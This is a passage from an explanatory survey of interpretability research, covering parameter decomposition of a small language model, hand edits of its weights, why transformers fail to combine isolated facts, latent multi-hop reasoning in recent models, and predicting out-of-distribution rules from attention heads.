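| Requirement | How training encourages it |
|---|---|
| The parts sum to the original weights | A leftover matrix Δ holds any difference, and a penalty keeps it small |
| Each input needs few parts | A penalty grows with the number of parts marked as needed |
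| Ablating any combination of unneeded parts leaves the output unchanged | The model has to give the same output under random and worst-case ablations |
| Each part is simple | Every part has rank one, and a penalty favours parts that few inputs need |

A separate network decides which parts count as needed. It receives the model's activations and gives each subcomponent *c* a causal importance *g*<sub>c</sub> between 0 and 1 at each token. A value of 1 means that the subcomponent has to stay fully on, and a value of 0 means that an experimenter should be able to remove any fraction of it. The mask for the subcomponent can therefore take any value from *g*<sub>c</sub> to 1:

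*m*<sub>c</sub> = *g*<sub>c</sub> + (1 − *g*<sub>c</sub>)*r*<sub>c</sub>, where *r*<sub>c</sub> is between 0 and 1.

Multiplying every subcomponent by its mask gives a new weight matrix,

*W*′ = Σ<sub>c</sub> *m*<sub>c</sub>*U*<sub>c</sub>*V*<sub>c</sub><sup>T</sup> + *m*<sub>Δ</sub>Δ.

The leftover matrix always has an importance of 0, so the model should be able to do without it. The masked reconstruction loss measures how much the new weights change the model's predictions over a batch of *B* texts:

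*L* = (1/*B*) Σ<sub>b</sub> *D*( *f*(*x*<sub>b</sub> | *W*), *f*(*x*<sub>b</sub> | *W*′) ).

Here *f*(*x* | *W*) stands for the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens when its weight matrices are *W*. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another and is 0 when they are the same.

Nobody can test every combination of masks, so Bushnaq and colleagues test some with random values of *r* and search for others that make the loss as large as possible. This search, called adversarial ablation, uses gradient ascent on the loss and changes only the masks that the causal importances allow to vary.

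The simplicity penalty discourages parts that serve two unrelated purposes. If a part is needed for *s* tokens, the penalty is roughly proportional to *s* log<sub>2</sub>(1 + *s*). A part that does one job on 50 tokens and another job on 50 other tokens scores 100 × log<sub>2</sub>(101), or about 666. Splitting it into two parts with one job each lowers the total to about 567. The split doesn't change the penalty on the number of needed parts, because each token needs one part either way. Bushnaq and colleagues aren't confident that their simplicity penalty is the best choice, and say that the field has no principled general measure of how simple a part is.

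### Why the parts must be removable in any combination

Two parts that cancel each other would both look unneeded under an easier requirement, where the output only has to stay the same when all the unneeded parts are off together. Parts cancel like this in the hand-built parity networks when both relevant task bits are on. One parity neuron adds 2 to the answer and its partner subtracts 2, giving 0. Ablating both still gives 0, although the network used both neurons to compute the answer. Ablating only one changes the answer to 2 or −2, so the stricter requirement correctly marks both as needed.

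The easier requirement would also allow a decomposition unrelated to how the network works. Each training input *x* could have its own part θ<sub>x</sub> that produces the network's output for *x* when all other parts are off. This part would have an importance of 1 on *x* and 0 on all other inputs. One more part, with an importance of 0 everywhere, could contain whatever makes the parts add up to the real weights.

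This decomposition adds up correctly, uses one part per input and reproduces every training output. But it is only a lookup table, which someone could build without knowing anything about the network's internals. It would be useless for predicting what the network does with a new input. The stricter requirement rules it out because the parts for other inputs would sometimes be partly on and interfere with the output.

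The same requirement would let researchers combine explanations. If one set of parts explains the model's output on one input and another set explains its output on a second, the two sets together should still give the right output on both. Researchers could then go from explaining single predictions to explaining a whole subtask, such as closing brackets.

### A language model in about 10,000 parts

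Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer model with 67 million parameters on part of the Pile, the text collection used to train the Pythia models. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into at most 38,912 subcomponents, leaving out the embeddings. About 10,000 were in use at the end, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each token position.

Unlike Michaud and colleagues, who had to choose a number of clusters, the researchers didn't have to choose the number of parts. When they allowed from half to four times as many subcomponents, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly different count. That number still depends on the strength of the penalties, which they set by hand.

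The parts themselves vary more between runs than their number does. The researchers repeated the decomposition from different random starting points and matched each subcomponent with the most similar one in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training and 1 for a perfect match. One possible reason is that a higher-rank mechanism can be divided into rank-one pieces in many ways. But grouping the subcomponents into larger components raised the similarity only to 0.32, although the grouping method was not carefully tuned. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, in which case each run finds only one of them.

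Switching off parts that the method marks as unneeded has a cost. The table shows the model's loss under different masks, without the leftover matrix. It also shows how far through its training the original model had reached the same loss:

| Subcomponents left on | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed ones, plus random fractions of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
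| Those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The subcomponents sum to very nearly the original weights, since leaving them all on barely changes the loss. But with only the needed subcomponents on, the model is only about as good as the original was after 12% of its training, so they leave out much of what it learned later. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder recovered only 10% of its training, but the models are too different for a close comparison.

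Adversarial ablation, which searches for harmful masks, is a harder test. The divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching, 3.8 after 80, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. For comparison, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. Ablating some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts therefore makes the model far worse than blind guessing, so the decomposition fails a literal reading of the any-combination requirement.

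Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the literal requirement is too strict. In a network with superposition, every inactive circuit may add a little noise to the output. Suppose 1,000 circuits each add or subtract 0.01 at random. The noise mostly cancels, typically leaving a total of about 0.3. An adversarial search could ablate all the circuits that subtract and keep the 500 or so that add, raising the total to about 5, even though the circuits would be irrelevant under almost any other ablation.

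They don't know how much robustness is enough, and suggest requiring it only for the ablations that people are likely to perform. That seems reasonable for someone who wants to edit a model and can check the result, but it would be a weak basis for guaranteeing that removing one capability leaves everything else intact.

### Parts that span attention heads

Many of the subcomponents respond to a recognisable kind of text. In one test, researchers gave a language model several inputs that activate a subcomponent and one that doesn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. When they ignored very small importances, the model did about as well as it did with the features of standard substitute networks.

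The attention subcomponents usually span several heads. An attention layer compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, and copies information from the tokens where the two match. In the model's second layer, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent together produce attention to recent tokens in several heads. Ablating that query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while ablating any of the others had little effect. A researcher who ablated one head at a time could easily miss that this is a single mechanism.

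### How many parts a prediction needs

To study one prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues keep the subcomponents fixed and train new causal importances for that prediction alone. For example, after "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. When training only required the selected subcomponents to work with all the others turned off, six were enough. Four carry to the next position the information that "princess" is female, and two make a pronoun more likely after the verb.

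With only these six subcomponents on, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895, higher than in the full model. But the probability fell below 0.0005 under adversarial ablation of the other subcomponents, because the six can't suppress other computations that favour a different word. When the researchers included adversarial ablation in the training, they got 150 subcomponents, and the probability was still 0.443 under adversarial ablation.

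They expect the same problem in most earlier work that finds subnetworks without adversarial ablation, which would include Lepori and colleagues' learned masks.

### Closing a bracket

In a longer example, the model is given the prompt "< u , v" and assigns the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. To make this prediction, it has to carry information about the opening bracket to the position of the *v*. The circuit for this prediction has 158 subcomponents, many of which respond to brackets or other delimiters.

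In the second layer, the query at the *v* is the general one that attends to recent tokens. It matches two keys at the opening bracket, one for recent tokens and one for punctuation and formatting. Attention then copies information about the bracket to the *v*, some of it from subcomponents that respond mainly to angle brackets.

In the third layer, this information helps trigger a more specific query for an opening delimiter. This query matches keys at the opening bracket that respond to various brackets and quotation marks, and attention copies more details about the type of bracket. Two subcomponents, one in the third layer's MLP and one in the fourth's, then make ">" more likely.

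Ablating the subcomponents in the full model supports this account:

| Subcomponents ablated | Probability of ">" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.547 |
| Attention output at the *v*, second layer | 0.015 |
| Attention output at the *v*, third layer | 0.020 |
| Attention output at the *v*, fourth layer, except one | 0.498 |
| Either of the two MLP subcomponents | 0.158 or 0.243 |
| Both MLP subcomponents | 0.046 |

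After the ablation in the third layer, the probability of ")" rose from 0.079 to 0.279. The model still predicted a closing bracket, but no longer distinguished between the kinds. The exception in the fourth layer is a subcomponent that seems to set the overall size of the activations. Ablating it ruins the prediction, but probably not because it holds information about brackets.

This description covers only some of the 158 subcomponents. The researchers found the paths with an attribution graph of the subcomponents, using gradients to estimate the strength of each link. The graph is not a full algorithm, because nobody could calculate the model's answer from the graph alone. Gradients can also underestimate an influence. For example, if a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, a small change to the source of a link will have almost no effect, but ablating that source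 completely might have a large one.

### Turning emoticons into surprised faces

Bushnaq and colleagues also used the decomposition to edit the model by hand. They wanted it to complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". They found six subcomponents in the third layer's MLP that were active on the first character of an emoticon and had little or no activity elsewhere, even when the same character appeared there. They needed this selectivity because most colons don't begin an emoticon, so they couldn't make "o" more likely after every colon.

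They chose one of these and left its input direction *V* alone, so it still responded to the start of an emoticon. They replaced its output direction *U* with one that favours the letter "o". If *u*<sub>o</sub> is the direction for "o" in the matrix that produces the model's token scores, the edited weight matrix is

*W*<sub>new</sub> = *W* − (*U* + α*u*<sub>o</sub>/‖*u*<sub>o</sub>‖)*V*<sup>T</sup>,

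where α sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is there because this subcomponent's input signal is negative at the start of an emoticon, and the two negatives make "o" more likely.

The edit worked. The researchers compared it with low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), a common method that trains a small correction to a weight matrix. They trained the correction to make the model predict "o" after the start of an emoticon and to leave other predictions unchanged. With 10 training examples, fine-tuning had fewer side effects than the hand edit within 20 tokens of an emoticon, but more elsewhere. With 947 examples, it had fewer in both places.

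The hand edit is therefore competitive only when examples are scarce. The researchers used the subcomponent itself to find the training examples, so fine-tuning also benefited from the decomposition. They say they picked this task because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents used only for emoticons. But this was the first editing technique they tried, and they expect better ones exist. The experiment is good evidence that this subcomponent does what they thought, but it doesn't show that most behaviours would be as easy to edit.

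### Recovering only the parts for chosen data

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of compute. Based on its published dimensions, the network that predicts causal importance has about 540 million weights, roughly eight times as many as the model being decomposed. Looking only for the parts that matter on particular inputs takes less compute.

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, tried this on GPT-2 Small with the stochastic method, using two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". They found 96 active subcomponents. Suppressing the directions of one or two of them made the model much less likely to name one athlete's sport correctly, with little effect on its answer for the other athlete.

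But two sentences use only a small part of the space of possible activations, and the training doesn't constrain what the subcomponents do elsewhere. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) therefore adds a second stream of ordinary text. On the chosen data, a few subcomponents have to reproduce the model's output even under adversarial ablation of everything else, including the leftover matrix Δ. On ordinary text, Δ always stays on, so it can hold all the mechanisms that the chosen data never use, and the method doesn't need to split them up.

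They applied this targeted decomposition to the four-layer model, using CSS, the code that styles web pages. It took about 7% as much computation as the full decomposition and found 1,638 subcomponents. A model containing only these had a divergence of about 0.6 from the original on CSS and at least 2 on English and other programming languages. Many of them are also active outside CSS, and ablating them all would damage other abilities, so the researchers ablated only some that are rarely active elsewhere, including one for indentation in CSS but not in Python. This made the model worse at CSS and left its performance on other languages nearly unchanged.

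The researchers also decomposed a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside its embeddings, using just two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers usually complete with "np" and "pd". The method found 248 subcomponents, some of which mattered for only one of the prompts. Ablating those removed the model's ability to complete that prompt, while the divergence on other text stayed below 0.01. When the researchers left out the stream of ordinary text, ablating any subcomponent they found had large side effects.

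In a stricter test, the researchers swapped the output directions of subcomponents for the two prompts. They chose two pairs in advance and tried no others. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and its predictions on most other tokens hardly changed. The subcomponents were not trained for this swap, so its success is better evidence of mechanistic faithfulness than an accurate reconstruction. It is still an easy case, because the model only has to recall a short, fixed sequence.

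The parts also depend on the chosen data. On the same two prompts, the targeted method found 77 subcomponents in the four-layer model, while the full decomposition had marked 1,708 as active. If two mechanisms in the same matrix are always active together in the same proportion on the chosen data, the method can merge them into one part. A user who wants to separate two subtasks therefore has to include data on which only one of them is active.

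Both the full and the targeted method can miss backup mechanisms. If a model can produce the same answer in two ways, the penalty on needed parts favors keeping one and ignoring the other. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a toy model to copy a number in two redundant ways, and the method missed many of the subcomponents involved. They saw no sign of this in the 12-layer model, but found preliminary evidence that the method missed backups for CSS. Ablating every CSS subcomponent the method found might therefore leave some of the model's ability to write CSS intact.

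## Why some networks fail to combine facts they know

Csordás and colleagues found a network that had learned addition twice, once for each place it was needed. Such duplication can also explain failures on unfamiliar inputs. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on questions that require two facts, such as what year Barack's wife was born. The networks could recall every fact alone but failed to combine some of them, and the researchers traced the failure to where in the network the facts were stored.

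### Facts seen together and facts seen alone

The data describe 2,000 invented entities and 200 relations. Each entity has 20 relations, and each leads to another random entity, which makes 40,000 single facts. With real names, two of these facts might be "Barack, wife, Michelle" and "Michelle, born in, 1964". Together they give the combined fact "Barack, wife, born in, 1964". The network receives the first three items and has to output the fourth immediately, without writing down "Michelle".

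In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a network on 40,000 single facts and 273,600 combinations of them. They chose 5% of the facts at random and left them out of all the combinations. These 2,000 are the isolated facts, and the other 38,000 are the familiar facts. The test questions were new combinations of either two familiar facts or two isolated facts. Those that combine isolated facts are out of distribution.

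### Delayed generalisation

The eight-layer network learned over 99% of its training data in about 14,000 steps. Up to that point, it had never got more than 9.2% of the new combinations of familiar facts right. With further training, its accuracy on these combinations approached 100% after about 50 times as many steps. This pattern, in which a network generalises long after it has fitted its training data, is called grokking. On combinations of isolated facts, the network showed no sign of success even after 2 million steps.

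Wang and colleagues explain the delay by how much each solution has to store. A network that memorises everything needs 313,600 entries, one for each single or combined fact. A network that looks up two facts in turn needs at most 78,000, even if it keeps two copies of every familiar fact. Training finds the memorised solution sooner, but a penalty on large weights then favours the one that stores less. As this explanation implies, the network generalised earlier when the penalty was stronger or when there were more combinations per fact. With 18 combinations for every familiar fact, it reached 96.7% accuracy on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data.

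### One question through the layers

After this long training, the network answers "Barack, wife, born in" in two stages:

| Layers | At the position of "wife" | At the position of "born in" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Look up Barack's wife and store "Michelle" | Keep "born in" for later |
| 6 to 8 | Nothing that affects the answer | Receive "Michelle", look up her year of birth and output 1964 |

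The early layers also contain Michelle's year of birth, because the network needs it to answer "Michelle, born in" directly. But by the time the network has worked out "Michelle" as the intermediate answer to the longer question, the early layers have already run, so the late layers need their own copy of the fact.

Training creates that copy only if it lowers the loss. If "Michelle, born in, 1964" is a familiar fact, many training questions end with it, and storing it in the late layers helps with all of them. If it is an isolated fact, the copy in the early layers is enough for every training example, so the network never uses weights to store a second one.

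### Two lookups side by side

The same kind of network succeeded at comparing facts. Each of 1,000 entities had 20 attributes, such as age, and each attribute had one of 20 values. Given an attribute and two entities, the network had to output whether the first entity's value was smaller than, equal to or larger than the second's. Wang and colleagues again kept 10% of the facts out of all the training comparisons. The network eventually compared both these facts and the others correctly, but again only after training far past the point where it had fitted the data.

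In a comparison, the network can do both lookups at the same time because neither needs the other's result. The early layers find Anna's age at Anna's position and Ben's age at Ben's position, and the late layers compare the two numbers. The network therefore needs only one copy of each fact, in the early layers, and the late layers don't depend on which facts the numbers came from. The network divides the two tasks differently, even though a person might describe both as "find two facts and use them". This difference determines whether it can handle isolated facts.

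### Evidence for the circuits

Wang and colleagues read the intermediate activations with the logit lens, which multiplies an activation by the network's output matrix to get a score for each token. After layer 5, the correct middle item had the highest score at "wife". This was also true for isolated facts, so the failure occurs in the late layers.

The network doesn't necessarily use an item that researchers can read. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* and could read the middle item for 92% of familiar facts while the network was still only memorising. To test whether the network used the item, Wang and colleagues also did causal tracing. They changed "wife" to another relation that led to a different answer, copied the resulting activation into the original run, and counted how often the prediction changed. The activation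 at "wife" after layer 5 had very little effect when the network had just fitted its training data, and much more after grokking. So the network had the middle item early on but learned to use it only later.

Ye and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by combining isolated facts with familiar ones. Their network eventually learned to combine an isolated first fact with a familiar second one, but it always failed when the second fact was isolated. They then changed the training combinations so that certain facts appeared only in the first position, never in the second. The network failed on new questions that needed those facts second but still succeeded on questions that needed them first, as expected if the late layers store only the facts that training has required there.

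Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, tried to supply the missing copies by training only the late layers of an ordinary network on the isolated facts, using internal activations as inputs instead of tokens. Accuracy rose substantially on the combinations that had failed, although the network had still seen none of these facts in a combination.

### Sharing weights between layers

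Wang and colleagues' explanation also suggests having the late layers use the same weights as the early ones, so that every fact in the early layers would be available later too. When the researchers made the last four layers share their weights with the first four, the network learned to combine isolated facts, though much more slowly than familiar ones. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) reports a similar result for a four-layer network that repeats its layers.

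Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with two architectures and two kinds of data, including sentences based on Wikidata, a public database of facts. The table gives accuracy with shared weights:

| Architecture and data | Only first fact isolated | Only second fact isolated | Both isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, made-up facts | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama-style, made-up facts | 99% | 83% | 54% |
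| GPT-style, Wikidata | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| Llama-style, Wikidata | 98% | 74% | 62% |

With separate weights, the network stayed near chance whenever the second fact was isolated. A circuit found in one network thus led to a remedy that worked in others. Few of the circuits in earlier sections have done this.

But sharing weights both gives the late layers the missing facts and pushes the network to represent an entity the same way wherever it occurs. Zhang and colleagues compared an entity's activation as a middle item in layer 5 with its activation as an input in layer 1. The cosine similarity was 0.00 with separate weights and 0.81 with shared ones. The late layers may therefore fail partly because the network represents "Michelle" as an intermediate result very differently from "Michelle" as an input.

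In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) attribute most of the failure to this mismatch. When they added training examples in which the input "Michelle" has the answer "Michelle", networks could combine facts they had never seen together, without shared weights. Even a one-layer model could do this, although it has no late layers in which to look up a second fact. It had learned to associate the starting entity directly with the final answer.

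That shortcut worked almost perfectly with only one type of first relation, but accuracy fell steadily as the number rose to nine. It would probably be much less useful for Wang and colleagues' data, where every entity has 20 relations. Still, it means correct answers about isolated facts don't prove that a network performs two lookups.

Shared weights don't produce a fully general rule for combining facts either. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught networks with shared weights 2,000 new facts after the main training. The networks could soon use a new fact as the first step of a question, but when they needed it as the second step, they found the right middle item and then failed. Storage alone doesn't easily explain this failure, because shared weights should make a new fact available at both steps.

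### How much data a combination needs

In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025, earlier titled *The Coverage Principle*), Chang, Park and colleagues approach the problem from the data instead of the circuit. Suppose that in the training data, "Barack, wife, born in" and "Malia, mother, born in" have the same answer. This is evidence that "Barack, wife" and "Malia, mother" are interchangeable. If the data also contain the answer to "Malia, mother, birthplace", a learner can substitute one for the other and answer "Barack, wife, birthplace".

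The coverage of a dataset is every input that such swaps can reach from a training example. A stricter version counts two fragments as interchangeable only if they have given the same result in at least *k* shared contexts. Chang and colleagues proved that, if a task uses *n* different tokens, a learner that relies on swaps needs a number of two-step examples roughly proportional to

*n*<sup>*c*</sup>, where *c* = 2.5 − 0.5/*k*.

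For *k* = 2, the exponent is 2.25. The measured exponent in GPT-2-style networks was 2.26, so doubling the number of tokens requires almost five times as many examples. The exponent was the same for networks with 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters, which suggests that increasing model size doesn't solve the problem. For three-step questions, the exponent was 2.58, but it fell to 1.76 when the networks wrote out the intermediate results. Yao, Du and colleagues similarly found in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* that the data needed grows exponentially with the number of steps, while the number of layers needed grows linearly.

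Coverage also predicts when a network will split what looks like one subtask. Chang and colleagues designed a task in which one input affects both the middle item and the final step. Fragments with the same middle item are then interchangeable only if they also share that input. After extremely long training, a network reached 96% accuracy. But it had formed a separate representation of each middle item for each value of that input, so a researcher looking for one representation of the middle item would not have found it.

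Coverage depends only on the data, so it can't explain why sharing weights helps. Chang and colleagues treat reusing one operation at different steps as a separate way to generalise. Describing the circuit therefore adds information that a description of the data leaves out.

### Two-step questions in language models

A model can avoid this difficulty by writing out the middle item. Once it has written "Michelle", the word is part of its input, and the early layers can look up the second fact. The experiments above therefore test what a model can do before it writes anything, and they use random facts that are much tidier than ordinary text.

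Some results from larger models fit the same pattern. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on made-up facts, and the models completely failed to combine them without written reasoning. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* tests real facts, and excludes questions that a model could answer because the starting entity and the answer often occur together. The best models could combine 80% of the facts when the middle item was a country, but only 5% when it was a year. This may be because ordinary text combines facts about countries more often.

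It is less clear that large models use the same circuit. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) presents evidence that Google's Gemma-2-27B works out the middle item before the answer in puzzles given in the prompt. But *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether early layers generally handle the first fact and later layers the second. According to Lin and colleagues, it found that the answer can become readable before the middle item does.

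Current models are much better at these questions than older models. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt asked models questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Without written reasoning, GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-step questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 31% and Gemini 3 Pro 60%. Gemini 3 Pro got 89% right when it only had to add two numerical facts, which it can look up in parallel. This matches the contrast between combination and comparison, although the questions differ in other ways.

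Rohan Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, tested two newer OpenAI models on 24 questions in September 2026. One set asked for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname, where the inventor is the one whose name a capital's airport bears. Describing the capital less directly added steps:

| How the question identifies the capital | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
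|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| As the last capital downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but through Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Rohan Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five steps and Sol two or three. This was an informal test, but the difference is large.

The improvement may be partly due to shared weights. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future…* (Kahn, 2026) reports that part of Astra sends activations through the same layers more than once, as in the experiments with made-up facts. Rohan Subramani suspects this helps because it gives the model several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers*, Raschka notes that OpenAI has not officially confirmed the design, and thinks better training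 and data probably contributed more. Gemini 3 Pro's results came before Astra, so models in general were already improving. Separating the two causes would require a version of Astra with the same training but no repeated layers.

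## Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs from a model's internals

Wang and colleagues looked for their circuit after they had seen which two-step questions the networks got wrong. It is harder to examine a model only on familiar inputs and then predict what it will do on unfamiliar ones. Two studies tried this. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) predicted which of two rules a small network would follow. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted whether a language model's answers would be correct. Their results seem to conflict on whether a pattern inside a model has to cause a behaviour in order to predict it.

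### Two rules that agree on the training data

Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones, reading from left to right. Half the training strings were properly nested and the other half had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so both rules classified every training string correctly.

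They give different answers for the string "())(":

| Read so far | Opening brackets | Closing brackets |
|---|---|---|
| ( | 1 | 0 |
| | 1 | 1 |
|) | 1 | 2 |
|)( | 2 | 2 |

The totals are equal, so the string is valid under the counting rule. But after three symbols there are more closing brackets than opening ones, so it is invalid under the nesting rule. The researchers excluded such strings from the training data and tested each network on 1,000 of them. A network that always applies the nesting rule would classify them all as invalid and score 100%, while one that always applies the counting rule would score 0%.

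The networks had one to three layers, with two or four attention heads in each. The researchers also varied the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and trained 15 copies of each design with different random starting weights and data orders. All 270 networks classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly.

### A rule that appears only on unfamiliar strings

On the unfamiliar strings, the networks formed three clusters. One followed the counting rule and included 61 of the 90 one-layer networks, which scored exactly 0%. Another mostly followed the nesting rule, though only three networks followed it perfectly.

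The third cluster contained 18 networks that looked only at the first symbol. They called a string valid if it began with an opening bracket and invalid otherwise, which gave a score of about 55%. The table compares this heuristic with the two rules:

| String | In the training data? | Counting | Nesting | First symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | Strings like this | Valid | Valid | Valid |
|)) | Strings like this | Invalid | Invalid | Valid |
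|)( | No | Valid | Invalid | Valid |
| ))(( | No | Valid | Invalid | Invalid |

The 18 networks can't have relied on the first symbol for familiar strings, because that rule gives the wrong answer for about half of the invalid ones. No test of the finished networks' answers on familiar strings would therefore have revealed the heuristic. Li and colleagues suggest that it is left over from early in training, and that the networks learned to override it only on the kinds of string they were trained on. All 18 had one layer and were trained without weight decay, which might have removed the leftover circuit. Many one-layer networks that ended up counting also scored about 55% at some point during training. The researchers did not locate the circuit, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

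Knowing how a network was trained was not always enough to predict its rule either. One-layer networks never learned the nesting rule and two-layer networks usually leaned towards it, but three-layer networks varied widely. In some cases, changing only the random starting weights or the order of the data shifted the score by more than 90 percentage points.

### Heads that track nesting

The networks produce their output at an end-of-string marker, so Li and colleagues examined how strongly each head attends to each bracket from that position. They call a bracket a violation if the string up to and including it has more closing brackets than opening ones. In "())(", only the third bracket is a violation.

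A hierarchical attention head is one whose attention separates the violations from the other brackets. Either every violation gets more attention than every other bracket, or the reverse. To qualify, a head had to do this on at least 80% of the strings that contain both. Nearly all of these heads were of two types:

| Type of head | Attends most to | In "()))" | In "())(" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation-detecting | Violations | Symbols 3 and 4 | Symbol 3 |
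| Sign-matching | Violations if the last symbol is one, otherwise the other brackets | Symbols 3 and 4 | Symbols 1, 2 and 4 |

Among the networks that had hierarchical heads on familiar strings, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% only the violation-detecting type, and 8% both.

Having such a head was a good sign that a network would check nesting. Of the two- and three-layer networks with at least one, 96% classified more than half of the unfamiliar strings as invalid. Lacking one was less informative, since about a third of the networks that classified most of these strings as invalid had no such head. A transformer can also check nesting while attending equally to every bracket, which may explain some of these cases.

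The researchers then tried to predict the behaviour of networks they had not used to fit their predictors. They measured success with the AUROC, here the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Information used | New networks, known training settings | New networks, new training settings |
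|---|---|---|
| Whether the network has a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics about attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Number of layers, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When many networks have already been trained in the same way, the training settings alone predict a new network's rule better than its attention patterns do, partly because none of the one-layer networks nest. There is then little need to look inside the new network. But if nobody has tried the settings before, they are almost useless for predicting the rule, while the attention patterns still help.

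### Ablation can strengthen the rule

If hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule, ablating them should make a network nest less. Li and colleagues tested this by forcing every head in a network to spread its attention equally over all earlier tokens. This made networks with violation-detecting heads nest less, but networks with sign-matching heads nest more, although the presence of either kind of head had predicted nesting about equally well. Results were similar when they ablated one head at a time, or replaced each head's attention with its average pattern.

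The example "())(" suggests a possible reason. A sign-matching head attends to every symbol except the one that breaks the nesting rule, so later layers may receive much the same information as they would from a properly nested string. This would fit the researchers' suggestion that these heads malfunction on unfamiliar strings. They also suggest that the heads could be a side effect of learning to nest, but they did not test either explanation.

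The reversal is less striking given that it holds for heads that are sign-matching on the unfamiliar strings, whereas the predictions above relied on how heads behave on familiar ones. About a quarter of the heads that are sign-matching on familiar strings switch to favouring violations on unfamiliar ones. When the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablating either type tended to reduce nesting. Heads classified on unfamiliar strings also predict nesting, so a pattern can still predict a rule that it works against, but the evidence for this comes from observing the heads on the unfamiliar inputs themselves.

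The same ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues suggest that networks have backup circuits that make up for the missing attention patterns on familiar strings but become unreliable on unfamiliar ones. Most ablation experiments in the earlier cases used familiar inputs, so a part that seemed unnecessary in them might still affect what the model does with other inputs.

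### Forming questions in English

Li and colleagues also studied 79 language models that turn statements into questions. Given "The cat does chase the mice that do run", the model should produce "Does the cat chase the mice that do run?" It could do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb (a word such as "does") or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. In the training data these were always the same word. They differ in "The cat that doesn't sleep does run", where the correct question begins with "Does" but moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't".

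The models shared a design and differed essentially only in their random starting weights and data order. The researchers looked for a head in the first three layers that attended strongly to the main auxiliary in familiar sentences, and found one in 59 models. Their reported figures imply that about 45 of these 59 favoured the main auxiliary on unfamiliar sentences, compared with about 8 of the 20 models without such a head. The head is therefore useful evidence of how a model will treat unfamiliar sentences, but much weaker evidence than in the bracket networks.

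Ablating these heads changed the average score on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point, and accuracy on familiar sentences stayed perfect. The pattern therefore predicted the rule here but did not noticeably help or hinder it. For this reason, the researchers describe the reversal in the bracket networks as a "proof of existence" rather than a general result.

### Swapping intermediate results between prompts

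Huang and colleagues worked mainly with one language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to predict which of its answers would be right when the form of a question changed. They began with tasks for which earlier research had proposed the intermediate results a model needs. In one, the model has to say whether an item's price falls within a given range, so it needs to check that the price is above the lower limit and below the upper limit.

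Researchers used interchange interventions to find where the model holds the results of its subtasks. They run the model on two prompts, copy part of the activations from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes as their hypothesis predicts. For example, the model should answer yes when asked whether $12 is between $10 and $15, and no for $8. If the activations copied from the $8 run into the $12 run hold the result of the lower-limit check, the answer to the $12 prompt should change to no.

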